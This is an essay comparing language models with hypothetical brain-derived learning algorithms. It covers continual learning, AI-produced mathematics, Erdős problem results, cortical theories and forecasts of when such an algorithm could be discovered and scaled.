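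The method's most important limit is that the teacher can pass on only what the model understands from its context. If the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook, the teacher can't teach it. One way around this would be to go in small steps. The model would study the first chapter, absorb it into its weights, and then read the second chapter already understanding matrices, much as a human student does. No experiment described here has shown this working over a long chain of new concepts. Byrnes says that if it did work, the learning would come from the code that runs the training and not from imitation. He is right, but a language model with this method added would still count as the incumbent absorbing a new method.

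*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) made a broader comparison, running eight methods through the same tests on one 8-billion-weight model. No method did well at everything. With a method that rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights alone, the model learned a finance task quickly, then lost almost all of the gain when it moved on to biology. Self-distillation was the only method to finish a series of three tasks with every score at or above where it started. It was bad at replacing outdated facts, for which reinforcement learning worked best, provided the rewards were reliable. The test used a modified version of self-distillation in which the teacher was the model from the previous stage. This pulls the student back towards what it learned earlier, which may explain part of the weakness.

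Cumulative learning may therefore be a harder problem than forgetting. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that larger pretrained models forget much less, and points out that developers already train language models in several very different stages without each stage erasing what the model learned in the last. Some companies also update models that are already in use. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has retrained its Composer model on data from real users as often as every five hours. In cumulative learning, what someone already knows helps them learn more. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the old ones. The essay says language models are still weakest at this kind of learning, and leaves open whether better combinations of existing methods will be enough.

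### How efficiently people and models learn

People seem to learn from far less data than language models do. A child hears very roughly 10 million words a year, so about 200 million by age 20. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which is some 50,000 times as many words. Critics take this as a sign that language models need a different learning algorithm, while defenders of deep learning say the gap is smaller than it looks.

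One of their corrections is to include what children see. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry one byte a second, that comes to about 10^14 bytes, more than all of Llama 3's text. LeCun has popularised a similar calculation, though he uses it to argue that text alone is too little to learn from. People who are born blind grow up with normal intelligence, so most of those bytes can't be essential, and counting them doesn't close much of the gap.

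A better argument is that language models learn dozens of languages along with law, medicine and programming, which is far more than any person learns. A model that needed only one person's knowledge could presumably be trained on less text, but nobody has trained a model to match an adult's abilities using only as many words as a child encounters.

An even fairer comparison is between an educated adult and a model that has finished pretraining, with both given something new. On most levels of ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester. In the experiment on natural disasters, the articles came to about 200,000 tokens and the training questions to about five times that. A person would read the articles once, but few people would then get every detail right on 89% of the questions. So the gap does look much smaller than 50,000 to one for a single new task, but there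 is no comparable evidence that it has closed when learning takes years and each idea builds on earlier ones.

### New mathematics as evidence

Open problems in mathematics test whether language models can go beyond what people have written, since no text contains the answers. Claimed solutions need to be checked against the existing literature. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of Erdős's problems, didn't know about.

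Epoch AI has since run a much more careful test. Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and five AI models attempted them with no human help (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each model had one try per problem, $300 of computation and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

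Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts. In total, it solved five of the problems, at a cost of more than $220,000. It solved two of the five on every attempt, ten attempts in all, but solved none of the other 63 problems in 172 attempts, so repeated attempts alone were not going to solve the whole list. Requiring a Lean proof does make the test harder than ordinary research. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

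A few weeks later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly written by a stronger model it had not released. They contain results on 372 groups of problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the 4,000. The most striking claim is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes a mathematician as saying that a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal".

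Independent mathematicians have not verified the collection as a whole. About 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof, but according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed as of 10 October that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's September paper on the Navier-Stokes equations doesn't match its Lean proof, although Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem. OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of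 the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the majority that have no Lean proof.

Bloom's list provides the best outside evidence because he chose the problems before the release. As of 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the list's 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's manuscripts.

The simplest version of the imitation ceiling, that language models can't go beyond what humans already know, is wrong. Even if all 722 manuscripts were worthless, Astra's Lean proofs in Epoch AI's own test would refute it, because nobody had proved those results before and a program checked the proofs.

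The October release doesn't clearly contradict Byrnes's more careful claim, which is that mathematicians who read AI proofs mostly understand them within concepts they already have, unlike when they spend years learning a new field. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and OpenAI has presented many separate answers, not a theory in which later results depend on concepts invented for earlier ones. Some of the proofs may contain such concepts, but it is hard to tell because many of the manuscripts are very badly written. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a mathematician who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, according to Infobae. That would count against Byrnes if true,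 since choosing good questions is a large part of research. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about it.

Mathematics also suits language models unusually well, because people have written a great deal of it and software can check the answers. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that language models could run a company.

### What a decisive test would look like

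The thought experiment about linear algebra could be run as a real experiment, and the views in dispute predict different results. Developers would train a frontier-sized model on data that excludes linear algebra, confirm that it has learned none of the subject, and then give it the textbooks under several conditions. They would score it on problems that the books don't answer, including a series in which each problem requires a concept developed to solve the previous one.

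| Condition | Byrnes is right | Context is enough | Weight updates are needed, and work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, textbooks in context | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Fixed weights, textbooks and months of its own notes | Fails | Succeeds | Improves a little, then stops |
| Model retrains itself on what it has worked out | Improves a little, then stops | Succeeds | Keeps improving |

A second model, trained normally with linear algebra included, would show whether a model could solve the problems at all. In a harder version of the test, the model being tested would get no textbooks, only the practical problems that led people to invent the subject.

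Training a model without linear algebra to test this would be very expensive, because it needs a full pretraining run for a model that nobody could sell. Physics, statistics and computing also use linear algebra, so removing it would leave gaps in the model's knowledge of those subjects. A small model would be cheaper, but if it failed, advocates of language models could fairly blame its size.

A more practical test would give ordinary models a long series of related jobs. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) already does this on a modest scale in six real-world domains, and it is designed to separate what a system learns along the way from what it could do at the start. In one task, a database's structure changes halfway through, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. An extended version could run for months and give each job the same amount of computation. At regular intervals,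 a fresh copy of the system would attempt the same jobs. If the experienced system's lead over the fresh copy kept growing, ordinary models would have acquired the kind of learning they now lack.

If the lead levelled off, that would support Byrnes's view of the models tested. Establishing his "not ever" would also require the plateau to stay in roughly the same place as models grew larger and their methods of updating improved.

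## Estimating when a brain-derived algorithm could be discovered

If people have a kind of learning that language models lack, a brain-derived rival can use it only once somebody discovers how it works. Discovery here means writing down a learning algorithm, taken from the brain, that would reach general intelligence if developers trained it at a large enough scale. The discoverer might not realise for years what the algorithm could do. Google researchers, for example, presented the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages.

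### Rival theories and what they can do

Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory is one theory of the cortex that has become working software. Hawkins, who founded Numenta to study the brain, thinks the cortex consists of many similar columns that each learn semi-independently. A column receives signals from a small patch of skin or retina. As the finger or eye moves, the column records what it sensed at each location, building a three-dimensional model of the whole object.

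*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of Monty, a program that works this way. Monty stores each object as a set of points, along with the angle and colour of the surface at each one. To identify something, it keeps a long list of hypotheses, each specifying an object, its rotation and a position on it. After every movement, Monty works out where its sensor would be under each hypothesis, compares what it senses with what it has stored for that location, and adjusts the hypothesis's score. If the two leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, it can tell them apart by moving its sensor straight to where the mug's handle should be.

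Monty learned 77 simulated household objects, each from 14 angles. It then had to identify them one at a time.

| Condition | Objects identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Angles seen in training | 98.6% |
| Errors added to what the sensor reports | 95.1% |
| New angles | 93.0% |
| Sensor errors and new angles | 88.1% |
| Sensor errors, new angles, and every surface the same blue | 73.1% |

Random guessing would get 1.3%, so even the last result is good, and Monty needed very little training to achieve it. But its programmers made the task easier by building in three-dimensional coordinates and the rule for updating a position after a movement, and by showing it isolated objects. Hawkins believes the cortex uses the same machinery for abstract subjects such as mathematics. That is the part of his theory that matters for AGI, and this experiment didn't test it. Leadholm and colleagues call Monty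 "nascent". They weren't trying to reproduce the biology in detail, so Monty's success is only weak evidence that the cortex works as Hawkins thinks.

Progress since then has been steady and modest. In early 2026 the team was improving how Monty represents objects made of other objects, and had a prototype running in a physics simulator, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04 - Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026). An earlier design paper, *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), described Monty as a simple first-generation system whose principles would carry over to more intelligent ones, which may be true, but nobody has shown it yet.

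The theorists disagree about something as basic as the brain's main learning rule, so at least one side is wrong. O'Reilly thinks the cortex approximates backpropagation, but Leadholm and colleagues say attempts to find backpropagation in the brain conflict with several facts of neurobiology. Monty instead learns by associating things that occur together, although the laboratory test O'Reilly cites counts against that kind of rule.

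Deep learning may already have captured most of what the cortex does. One reader of Steven Byrnes's post noted that several network designs very different from the transformer perform about as well, and took this as a sign that scale matters more than design. Another reader replied that all these designs might share the same weakness. If the first reader is right, no large discovery about the cortex remains to be made, and whatever language models lack must come from elsewhere in the brain or from how people are raised and taught.

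Sceptics doubt that any of these theories is close. Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes the science historian Matthew Cobb as saying that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an essay from the computing research company Galois, argues that neuroscientists know a great deal about single neurons and a fair amount about which regions contribute to which abilities, but have very few theories about how a circuit of neurons carries out a function such as language or complex reasoning. Single neurons are also more complicated than the units in a neural network. One human neuron can apparently compute "one or the other but not both", which takes several artificial units.

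Byrnes thinks engineers need less understanding than this. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that simple components can produce recognisable behaviour for reasons too complicated for anyone to explain. Developers of language models know the training procedure in full but can't explain most of what the trained model does. Similarly, somebody could copy the brain's learning algorithm without understanding how an adult brain produces a sentence. He is right that this makes the job smaller, but finding the learning algorithm still requires understanding the brain's circuits, the level at which Galois finds the fewest theories.

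### Wiring maps

Better data could help. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Galois's statement that the only animal with a complete wiring map was a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons is therefore out of date. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. It had also recorded the activity of many of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times larger than that sample, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

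These maps can rule out theories that depend on connections the brain doesn't have. Researchers have also used the fly's map to simulate how the fly responds to the taste of sugar, and correctly predicted several of the neurons involved. But a map records connections at one moment, so it doesn't directly show the rule by which they change, which is what a learning algorithm is. Biologists published most of the worm's wiring in 1986, and 40 years later they still can't predict everything the worm does. The maps make a discovery somewhat more likely, but they don't help much in estimating when it might happen.

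### Who is paying for the search

Flourish is the largest known private investment in strictly brain-derived AI. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that the company raised money from investors including Bezos and Alphabet's venture arm, and that it is reverse-engineering real neurons. Flourish promises AI that runs on about as much power as a laptop. An algorithm could be that efficient without being generally intelligent, so Flourish might achieve this and still not find the algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

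| Organisation | What it is building | Money raised | Relation to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | AI based on how real neurons work | $500 million, at a $2.5 billion valuation | Derived from it |
| Thousand Brains Project | Software modelled on cortical columns | Non-profit, amount not known | Derived from it |
| The Biological Computing Co. | Living neurons attached to existing AI models | $25 million | Uses real neurons, but to improve current models |
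| AMI Labs | World models | Over $1 billion | Loosely inspired by it |
| Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns only by trial and error | Over $1 billion | Loosely inspired by it |
| World Labs | World models | $1 billion, at a reported $5 billion valuation | Little |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million, at a $1.45 billion valuation | Little |

The Thousand Brains Project is tiny by comparison. After decades of research inside the company, Numenta announced it as an independent non-profit with a team of about seven. The Biological Computing Co. (2026) describes its product as strengthening existing systems "rather than replacing them", so its success would mostly help language models and similar systems.

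Public funding has been less dependable. For twelve years, the US National Science Foundation funded the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, a large academic effort to connect neuroscience with AI. That funding was ending in 2025, according to the annual report of a related programme (MIT Quest for Intelligence, 2025). Galois calls the results of the European Union's Human Brain Project disappointing.

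The four looser alternatives in the table have together raised more than six times as much as Flourish. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs builds on a design called JEPA, which compresses sights and sounds into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary rather than every pixel or word. At Meta, a robot using a version of this design moved unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun's longer-term plan adds a second system that acts and learns from the results. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence has no product yet. The world models already in use are at an early stage, and Odyssey's chief executive told Transformer they were "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

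These companies could find an algorithm the brain uses without copying the brain. In the 1980s Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal difference learning, in which a system learns from changes in its own predictions of reward. Researchers later recognised the same algorithm in the brain's dopamine system. Silver, who studied under Sutton, might likewise arrive at one of the brain's methods without studying the brain. Such a discovery would matter just as much to whether language models reach general intelligence first. But AMI's and Ineffable's billions, even added to the effort going into neuroscience, don't show that a brain-derived algorithm is near.

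### Byrnes's 5 to 25 years

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes estimated that the next paradigm was "probably" 5 to 25 years away, or between 2030 and 2050. He expects superintelligence to follow very quickly after its discovery, so the same range covers both. He added that nobody really knows.

He defends the near end of the range by arguing that the field can change fast. GPT-4 appeared in 2023, only five years after the first large language models, and deep learning was still a marginal field in 2012. Developers of a new paradigm would also inherit the data centres and trained experts that language model developers had to wait for. Judging by where researchers are now, he doubts that anyone will succeed before 2030. He includes the far end because he sees no way to be confident that a hard scientific problem will be solved by 2050.

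The transformer already existed by 2018, so the years up to GPT-4 show how quickly companies can develop an idea once they have it. Deep learning's rise after 2012 also built on an existing idea, because researchers had been training networks with backpropagation since the 1980s. Both precedents are evidence about what happens after a discovery, so they are less helpful for Byrnes's main uncertainty, which is about the search for the algorithm.

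Suppose "probably" in Byrnes's range means 80%, with a 10% chance of an earlier discovery and a 10% chance of a later one. The chance of discovery in a given year, if nobody has succeeded yet, is then about 2% until 2030 and averages about 10% afterwards. For the chance to rise that much, the search would have to become about five times as productive. Money, cheaper computing and wiring maps might be enough, but Byrnes doesn't argue for an increase of that size.

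Hawkins made a similar forecast in a 2019 podcast interview, summarised in *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*. Seven of the 20 years have passed, and his own project is working on household objects. He could still be right, since progress could come late, but this is a reason not to treat an insider's sense of the pace of progress as a measurement.

### Scott Alexander's estimate from past advances

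In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Lindy's Law instead of insiders' judgement. Lindy's Law is the rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Alexander applies it to the gap between major advances in AI.

Suppose T years have passed since the last advance of a given size. If the present is a typical moment in the gap, the fraction of the gap already behind us is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that the next advance comes within t years is then

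P = t / (T + t)

Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and from that estimates a 50% chance of another advance that big within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he estimates a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should take seriously the possibility that it arrives soon.

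The next table extends his calculation to other starting points. The first four come from his list of landmarks, and the last is the year Vernon Mountcastle reported that neurons in the cortex are organised in columns, a finding that eventually led to Hawkins's theory.

| Last comparable step | T in years | Years until the chance reaches 25% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
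| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 0.7 | 83% | 93% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 | 53% | 74% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 | 38% | 61% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 | 14% | 30% |
| Cortical columns (1957) | 69 | 23 | 13% | 27% |

The answer depends almost entirely on how big the missing idea is, which can't be calculated from the formula. The formula also includes advances of every kind, whether or not they come from the brain. If only one in three new paradigms as important as the transformer came from the brain, the chance of a brain-derived one within three years would be about 8%, rather than 25%.

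The bottom row deals with this problem by covering only the brain. It treats the 69 years as a single search that hasn't yet succeeded. If we have no idea how fast such discoveries come, and so treat every rate as equally likely at the start, a failed search of T years leads to the same formula. A later starting date gives a higher chance of success. If we count from 2004, when Hawkins's book *On Intelligence* was published, the chance of success within ten years is 31%.

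Calendar years are a crude measure, though, because a year of research in 1960 involved far fewer people and much worse tools than a year today. If effort has doubled every ten years from the beginning, each decade contains as much work as all of previous history, so T and t are equal when measured in work, and the chance of success in the next decade is 50%. If effort doubles only every 20 years, the chance is 29%. Alexander makes this point less formally. He expects growing numbers of researchers to cancel out the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and he thinks the number of AI researchers is growing so fast that Lindy's Law, if anything, overestimates the wait.

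His argument works better for new AI paradigms in general than for a brain-derived one. Most researchers who have joined the field work on language models and add little to the search for the cortex's algorithm. Flourish's $500 million is a sign that this search is growing too, but one funding round isn't enough to establish a doubling time.

### The price of a human lifetime of computation

Perhaps researchers failed in the past because they couldn't afford the right experiments. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation a person's brain does while growing up. As Byrnes recounts in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, she started from a rate of about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so the total is

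10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

This would have cost about $10 million in 2019. In a reply to Byrnes's 2025 post, one commenter used a somewhat lower figure, 3 × 10^23 operations, and put the cost at roughly $200,000, falling to $30,000 within five years. The price per operation had dropped by a factor of about 15 between the two estimates. The two operation counts differ by little compared with the uncertainty about the brain. GPT-4's training used nearly 70 times as many operations as the commenter's figure for a lifetime.

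An experiment on the scale of a human childhood would cost $200,000, so a well-funded start-up could run hundreds and a university department could run a few. Many ideas in AI did nothing impressive until someone tried them with enough computing power, so a correct theory of the cortex might have looked unimpressive in 2005. The commenter thought that cheap computation should raise the estimated probability of a much better paradigm in the next decade, but not above about 25% by itself.

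Cotra gave this line of reasoning only 5% of the weight in her forecast, partly because it implied that AI should already have transformed the world. DeepMind had used 10^23 operations in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*. Several companies could have paid for ten times as much, yet none had produced such an AI. Byrnes replied that people can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist. This is a fair answer to Cotra, but it also implies that computing power isn't what holds back the search for one.

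Cotra also expected a computer to need around 1,000 times as many operations as a brain, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts. At the commenter's price, 10^27 operations would cost about $670 million. Byrnes thinks a computer would eventually need fewer operations than a brain. If thirty neurons send a wave of activity round in a loop, for example, a programmer could replace them with one line of code for a sine wave.

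Byrnes's low estimate of the computation needed weakens the part of his case that relies on cheap computation. He guesses that human-level AI will take about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, or 2 × 10^22 operations, which would have cost $200,000 at Cotra's 2019 price. If he is right, the cost of computing hasn't been a serious obstacle for years, and the fact that it is falling is no reason to expect a discovery soon. Cheap computation is a better argument for people who accept Cotra's larger estimates, because the experiments they think are necessary are only now becoming affordable.

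### Why nobody has found it yet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely make sudden leaps, because people will already have taken any large, easy gains. By this argument, if a far more powerful AI algorithm existed, someone would have found it.

Byrnes concedes that such leaps are rare, but offers some exceptions. Wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 could all have appeared much earlier. These examples show that people overlook useful ideas, but very few people were trying to improve suitcases. The confusion over how to infer causes from statistics is a closer match, because able researchers struggled with it for decades before Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework.

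He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians still hadn't proved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. The example supports him, because many brilliant people had wanted to solve the problem and it had stayed open for more than 160 years. It also gives reason to doubt that the brain's algorithm will be discovered within 25 years.

Byrnes considers the human brain his strongest reply, because it runs an algorithm that nobody has reproduced. He adds that this algorithm can't be very complicated, since the instructions for building a brain must fit in the genome. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. One reader objected that other machinery in the cell and the womb might supply part of the design. Byrnes answered that the genome specifies that machinery too.

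This reply refutes the claim that nothing is left to find, but it does little to show that anyone will find the algorithm soon. A short answer can be very hard to discover, just as the Riemann hypothesis is very hard to prove even though it takes only a sentence or two to state.

The longer a serious search has failed, the lower the estimate should be, so it matters when that search began. If it initially seems equally likely that competent researchers with the right tools have a 10% or a 2% chance of success each year, the probability that the 10% figure is correct falls to 40% after five years of failure and 15% after 20. Someone who thinks the search began with Mountcastle, or even with Hawkins's book, should therefore expect a long wait, while someone who thinks it became practical around 2020, once a lifetime's computation was cheap and the first wiring maps were available, can reasonably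 be more hopeful.

A probability of about 10% to 40% seems defensible for a strictly brain-derived discovery by the end of 2036. The lower figure is reasonable if the field's long record of failure is a good guide, and the higher one if money, data and cheap computing have recently improved the odds. A single good demonstration could justify a higher estimate. The most persuasive would be a brain-derived system mastering something its designers hadn't prepared it for, such as a program like Monty that began with mugs and soup cans and went on to learn a language from about as many words as a child hears.

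## Estimating how fast a new algorithm could be validated and scaled

If somebody wrote down the brain's learning algorithm tomorrow, developers would still have to get it running, show that it deserved a large investment, and train it at full size. Language models would keep improving in the meantime, so the new system would have to catch up with better models than today's.

### The arithmetic of catching up

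Epoch AI's index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards.

If a rival is G points behind and gains r points a year while language models gain 15, the gap shrinks by r − 15 points a year. The number of years the rival needs to catch up is

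t = G / (r − 15)

| Rival's gain per year | 20 points behind | 41 points behind (GPT-4's level) | 80 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or less | never | never | never |
| 20 | 4 years | 8.2 years | 16 years |
| 25 | 2 years | 4.1 years | 8 years |
| 35 | 1 year | 2.1 years | 4 years |
| 50 | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |

Increasing a rival's pace matters most when the rival is only slightly faster than the incumbent. For a rival at GPT-4's level, going from 20 points a year to 25 halves the time needed to catch up, while going from 35 to 50 saves less than a year. The leading models have not sustained even 20 points a year, but a newcomer with today's chips and experts could plausibly improve faster than they did.

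Catching up matters only if it happens before language models reach AGI. If AGI lies X points above Astra, language models gaining 15 points a year will reach it in X/15 years. A rival that starts at GPT-4's level and gains 35 points a year reaches AGI first only if X is more than 31. If it gains 20 points a year, X has to be more than 123, which is three times the distance from GPT-4 to Astra.

Testing makes the chase longer than the tests themselves. If the developers spend v years on trials before the rival starts to climb, language models gain another 15v points, and the total time becomes

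T = (G + rv) / (r − 15)

Two years of trials would raise the total time to catch up from 2.1 years to 5.6 for a rival gaining 35 points a year, and from 8.2 to 16.2 for one gaining 20. If the discovery takes ten years and the trend holds, the gap from GPT-4's level grows to 191 points, which would take almost ten more years to close even at 35 points a year.

The estimated catch-up time depends just as much on how fast language models improve. Epoch AI finds that models without step-by-step reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024. If the gains from reasoning ran out and all language models slowed to that pace, a rival that started at GPT-4's level and gained 20 points a year would catch up in 2.9 years instead of 8.2.

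### Why the index may mislead

Epoch AI's method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, it places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In the usual form of such a model, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

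A single capability score works if every system finds roughly the same benchmarks hard. Language models mostly do, because they learn in similar ways from similar text. But *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models, so no single difficulty score suits both, and it tries scoring four separate abilities instead. A brain-derived system might well have a profile closer to a person's, and a single score would then describe it badly.

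A brain-derived algorithm would start with almost no knowledge, so its score would stay near zero at first, even if it were the most important AI in the world, and then rise quickly as it learned to read and study. Its rate of improvement r would depend on when its developers taught it algebra as well as on how good the algorithm was. A rival that looked far behind could pass language models within months.

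Language models' gain of 15 points a year may be inflated too, because developers can train for particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting a date.

### Why small trials can miss a good algorithm

Researchers usually test a new algorithm by training small models with it and comparing them with small models of the established kind. They express the result as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs three times as much computation to reach the same performance, the gain is three. A small trial accurately estimates the gain for larger models if the gain is the same at every scale, but it often varies.

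In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated where a decade of improvement in language models came from. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team ran ablations, removing or replacing one component of a small transformer at a time. They tested activation functions, position encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a fixed accuracy in predicting text.

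Most of these changes made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains, including the one from switching from the older LSTM network to the transformer, multiply to a predicted 21.7-fold gain. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes in one model, they measured only a 7.9-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlapped.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million weights, to see how the gap changed with scale. They also trained a "retro" transformer without the later improvements. The retro and modern transformers improved with scale at almost the same rate, but the LSTM fell further behind. It needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

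For the computing budgets of 2023, about 10^22 operations, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 since the LSTM.

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | Yes |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | Apparently not |

The first two account for 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale. These figures are extrapolated a long way from very small models, so a slightly different slope would change them substantially. The last row may also leave out some growth. It includes a constant factor of two for mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20, increasing with scale.

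Like the transformer, a brain-derived algorithm could look poor in its first trials. If it were half as efficient as the transformer at 10^18 operations, and its relative efficiency doubled with each tenfold increase in computation, it would match the transformer at 10^19 operations and be 64 times as efficient at 10^25, but a researcher who tested it only at 10^18 would reject it.

That mistake is now cheap to avoid. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post gave a price of $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, a run of 10^18 operations costs less than a dollar and one of 10^22 costs about $7,000, so a start-up could afford a hundred of the larger runs. The imaginary algorithm would already be eight times better at 10^22 operations.

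In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) tests a model with 165 million weights, reviews past advances, and finds that the largest gains appeared only at large scale. One example is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became obvious only later. But Josephson thinks experiments on dozens or hundreds of modern chips are probably enough to identify such ideas. Forethought adds that these ideas become harder to miss as computing power grows. If the transformer had not been invented until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly overlook it.

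Finding the right settings for a new algorithm may take longer than raising the money to scale it. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published incorrect advice on how large to make a model for a given amount of data, and nobody corrected it until 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests this was because the error made little difference until training runs became huge, and because the experiments needed to expose it were expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with one older optimiser, although another group had made it perform almost as well as a newer one by choosing better settings. They warn that a different architecture might need years of similar work.

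A brain-derived system would have more settings to get wrong than a language model. A language model's developers can see within hours whether its predictions of text are improving. If a brain-like system learned nothing in its virtual world, the fault might lie in the learning algorithm, the rewards, or the world itself, or the developers might not have run it for long enough. Testing these possibilities separately could easily take longer than the training runs.

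### Whether it would suit existing chips

An algorithm can need few operations and still run slowly. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second but reads only about three terabytes a second from its memory. If each weight takes two bytes, the chip has to perform more than 600 operations with each weight it reads to run at full speed. Training a language model meets this condition because the chip applies the same weights to thousands of tokens at once. A brain sends irregular signals through trillions of separate connections, and a program that copied this directly would leave the chip idle most of the time while data arrived from memory.

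A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that nobody with one or two chips could build anything dangerous. The commenter estimated that an H100 can follow about 200 billion connections a second, so matching one brain would take 5,000 H100s. They also estimated that a data centre with a million chips would match only about 50 brains, because traffic between the chips would slow it down. The commenter got these figures from OpenAI's o3 model and hadn't checked them.

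Even if they are right, they count more against a basement laboratory than against a large company. At 50 times human speed, a 20-year upbringing would take about five months.

Byrnes doesn't think a program has to copy the brain connection by connection. He expects developers to train many copies in parallel and merge what they learn. Copies that share weights would use the chips much more efficiently, because each weight could be read from memory once and used for all of them. But if every copy keeps learning from its own experience, their weights diverge and the advantage disappears until the next merge. How much this matters depends on how often the algorithm has to change its weights, which nobody knows.

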